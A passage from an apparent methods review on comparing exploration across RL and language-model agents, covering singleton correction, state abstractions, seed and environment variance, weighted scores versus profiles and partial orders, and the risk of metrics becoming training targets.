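The correction estimates the true number of types seen once from the numbers seen two, three and four times, and it reverses the ranking. A flickering pixel or a misread file name could also add false types seen only once to an agent's log. In simulations, the number of types seen once eventually fell as error-free samples grew, but kept rising when there were errors, so a continued rise is a warning sign.

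The best candidate to choose the abstraction is whoever will use the result, because which differences matter depends on what the comparison is for. Someone testing a shop's software cares about page types, while someone studying what an agent likes to read cares about products. Similarly, for a robot arm that has to reach places, Hollenstein and colleagues suggest measuring the spread of its hand positions and ignoring the many joint angles that produce them. An agent's developers are a poor choice if they have already seen the logs, because they can find a rule under which their agent wins. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this.

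An evaluator can avoid drawing up categories by using a neural network to turn each observation into a list of numbers, then measuring the distances between them. The network's training then determines which observations count as similar, which is harder to inspect than a list of categories. The representation that METRA learns mostly encodes position, while a network trained to recognise objects might place two distant rooms with the same furniture close together. If each agent's own network supplies the distances, the two agents are measured on different scales. Using one fixed network that neither agent trained avoids that problem, and people can check it with pairs of observations that clearly ought to count as the same or as different.

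### Seeds, prompts and environments

Two runs of the same agent can differ as much as runs of two different agents, so the evaluator needs several random seeds, several wordings of the prompt and several environments, though these sources of variation don't count equally.

Suppose two agents each run in seven environments, with 15 seeds per environment. The gap between them has a standard deviation of 10 points across environments and another 10 across seeds within each environment. Treating all 105 pairs of runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, but the correct figure is 3.9. Doubling the seeds lowers the correct figure only to 3.8, while doubling the environments lowers it to 2.8.

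Akke and colleagues had seven datasets and 15 seeds per condition. To avoid understating the uncertainty in their intervals, they resampled in layers, drawing datasets first, then models, prompts and seeds. They note that the seven datasets set the effective sample size, even though they had some 40,000 pieces of written reasoning. An evaluator with a single environment can't estimate how much results vary between environments. In Kozachek and Srivastava's sandboxes, the ranking of models by whether they read beyond the introductory files barely carried over from one environment to another.

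Changing a prompt can affect an agent's behaviour a great deal or hardly at all. Akke and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty, and none of the exploration measures changed. But when they removed the list of past experiments from the prompt and left the models a statistical tool, the models' choices moved towards uncertain options and their stated intentions matched their actions better. Kozachek and Srivastava, by contrast, saw large changes from rewording alone. It is therefore worth varying both the agent's instructions and how much of its own past it can see.

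Chiu and Chao point out that two 95% intervals that don't overlap indicate a real difference, but there may still be one when they do overlap. An interval for the difference itself is more informative, especially if both agents ran in the same environments with the same starting conditions.

### One score, a profile or a partial order

After all this, the evaluator usually has several measures that disagree. A weighted score adds them up:

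score = w₁ × measure 1 + w₂ × measure 2 + …

A single weighted score ranks every pair of agents, which helps someone who has to pick one, and its weights are explicit. But the weights are hard to justify when nobody has said what the exploration is for. The score also double-counts measures that overlap, as it would have done with entropy and information gain in the Atari data.

A weighted sum can also overlook good all-rounders. Suppose three agents score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two measures. If the weights sum to 1, the third agent never wins, because it always gets 0.45 and one of the specialists always gets at least 0.5. In their work on automatic curricula, Yang and colleagues cite the general form of this problem as a reason for not adding up their measures.

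A profile reports the measures side by side. Ecologists have an elegant version for evenness, which Chiu and Chao use:

D(q) = (Σ p(s)^q)^(1/(1−q))

The profile includes three measures from the section on counting visits: coverage (q = 0), exp(H) (as q approaches 1) and 1/Σp(s)² (q = 2). As q rises and rare visits count for less, agent A's value falls from 10 to 1.6 and then 1.2, while agent B's stays at 5. The curves cross at a q of about one third, so A is more diverse only if rare visits are given nearly as much weight as common ones. If one agent's curve is higher at every q, that agent is more diverse whatever weight rare visits are given. The drawback is that readers may pick whichever part of a profile suits them.

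A partial order ranks one agent above another if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the pair stays unranked, as many pairs do under Viteri and colleagues' formal ordering of policies. Yang and colleagues' results in a maze illustrate this. All their methods learn sets of skills, and the table gives each result as a share of the best.

| Training method | State entropy | How much the skill reveals about the state | Distinctness of the least distinct skill | Distinctness of the median skill |
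|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| APT | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Randomly chosen intrinsic rewards | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| SMM | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ICM | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The partial order ranks seven of the ten pairs and leaves three unranked. UMOC beats the other four agents, APT beats SMM and ICM, and randomly chosen rewards beat SMM. An equally weighted score would put APT ahead of randomly chosen rewards, and APT would stay ahead until the second and fourth columns had nearly three times the weight of the others. Publishing that threshold with a weighted score shows readers how sensitive the ranking is to the choice of weights.

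A partial order needs no weights, and it stays the same under any change of scale, such as taking logarithms. But every added measure makes agreement less likely. Two unrelated measures agree by chance on half of all pairs of agents, four agree on one in eight, and ten agree on about one in 500. A single worthless measure can block a sound ranking, so choosing the measures is itself a way of weighting them. A partial order also doesn't account for noise. SMM and ICM differ by less than half a percent in the last column, which is too little to show which is better.

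A claim that one agent explores more broadly than another is hardest to manipulate when it rests on a partial order over a few measures fixed in advance. A weighted score makes more sense when someone must choose an agent for a known purpose, because they can then base the weights on that purpose.

### When a measure becomes a training target

None of these methods corrects for an agent having trained on the measure used to compare it. UMOC leads on every measure in the maze, so it would rank first under any choice of positive weights. But it works by switching between intrinsic rewards according to how much each has recently improved the agent's measures. For the tree-shaped maze, Yang and colleagues name the first three measures in the table as the ones UMOC used, and the fourth is closely related to the third. If UMOC used the same measures in this maze, its lead mainly shows that it can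 improve the measures it was designed to improve.

Another version, USOC, switched according to state entropy alone. In the tree-shaped maze it beat UMOC on entropy, 1,475 to 1,394, but scored 4 to 15% lower on the other three measures. In the illustrated run, three of its skills ended up on the same side of the tree. A target measure can therefore improve without any improvement in the properties it was meant to represent.

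Some evidence suggests that these measures remain useful as targets. For the Ant robot, their correlations with reward on a later navigation task were between 0.88 and 0.99 across six methods. But three of the six had almost the same, very poor reward, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between methods that worked and methods that didn't. DADS, an earlier method that did not use the measures to select its rewards, did best on all four, although it benefited from hand-tuning and prior knowledge about which parts of the state mattered.

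Hollenstein and colleagues recommend scoring the finished log with a measure that none of the algorithms uses. Scoring afterwards also allows more accurate estimates than an agent can compute during training. But developers can still tune their settings to a published measure, just as they can to known later tasks. An evaluator can make this harder by withholding some environments and fixing their state abstractions before any agent has run in them.
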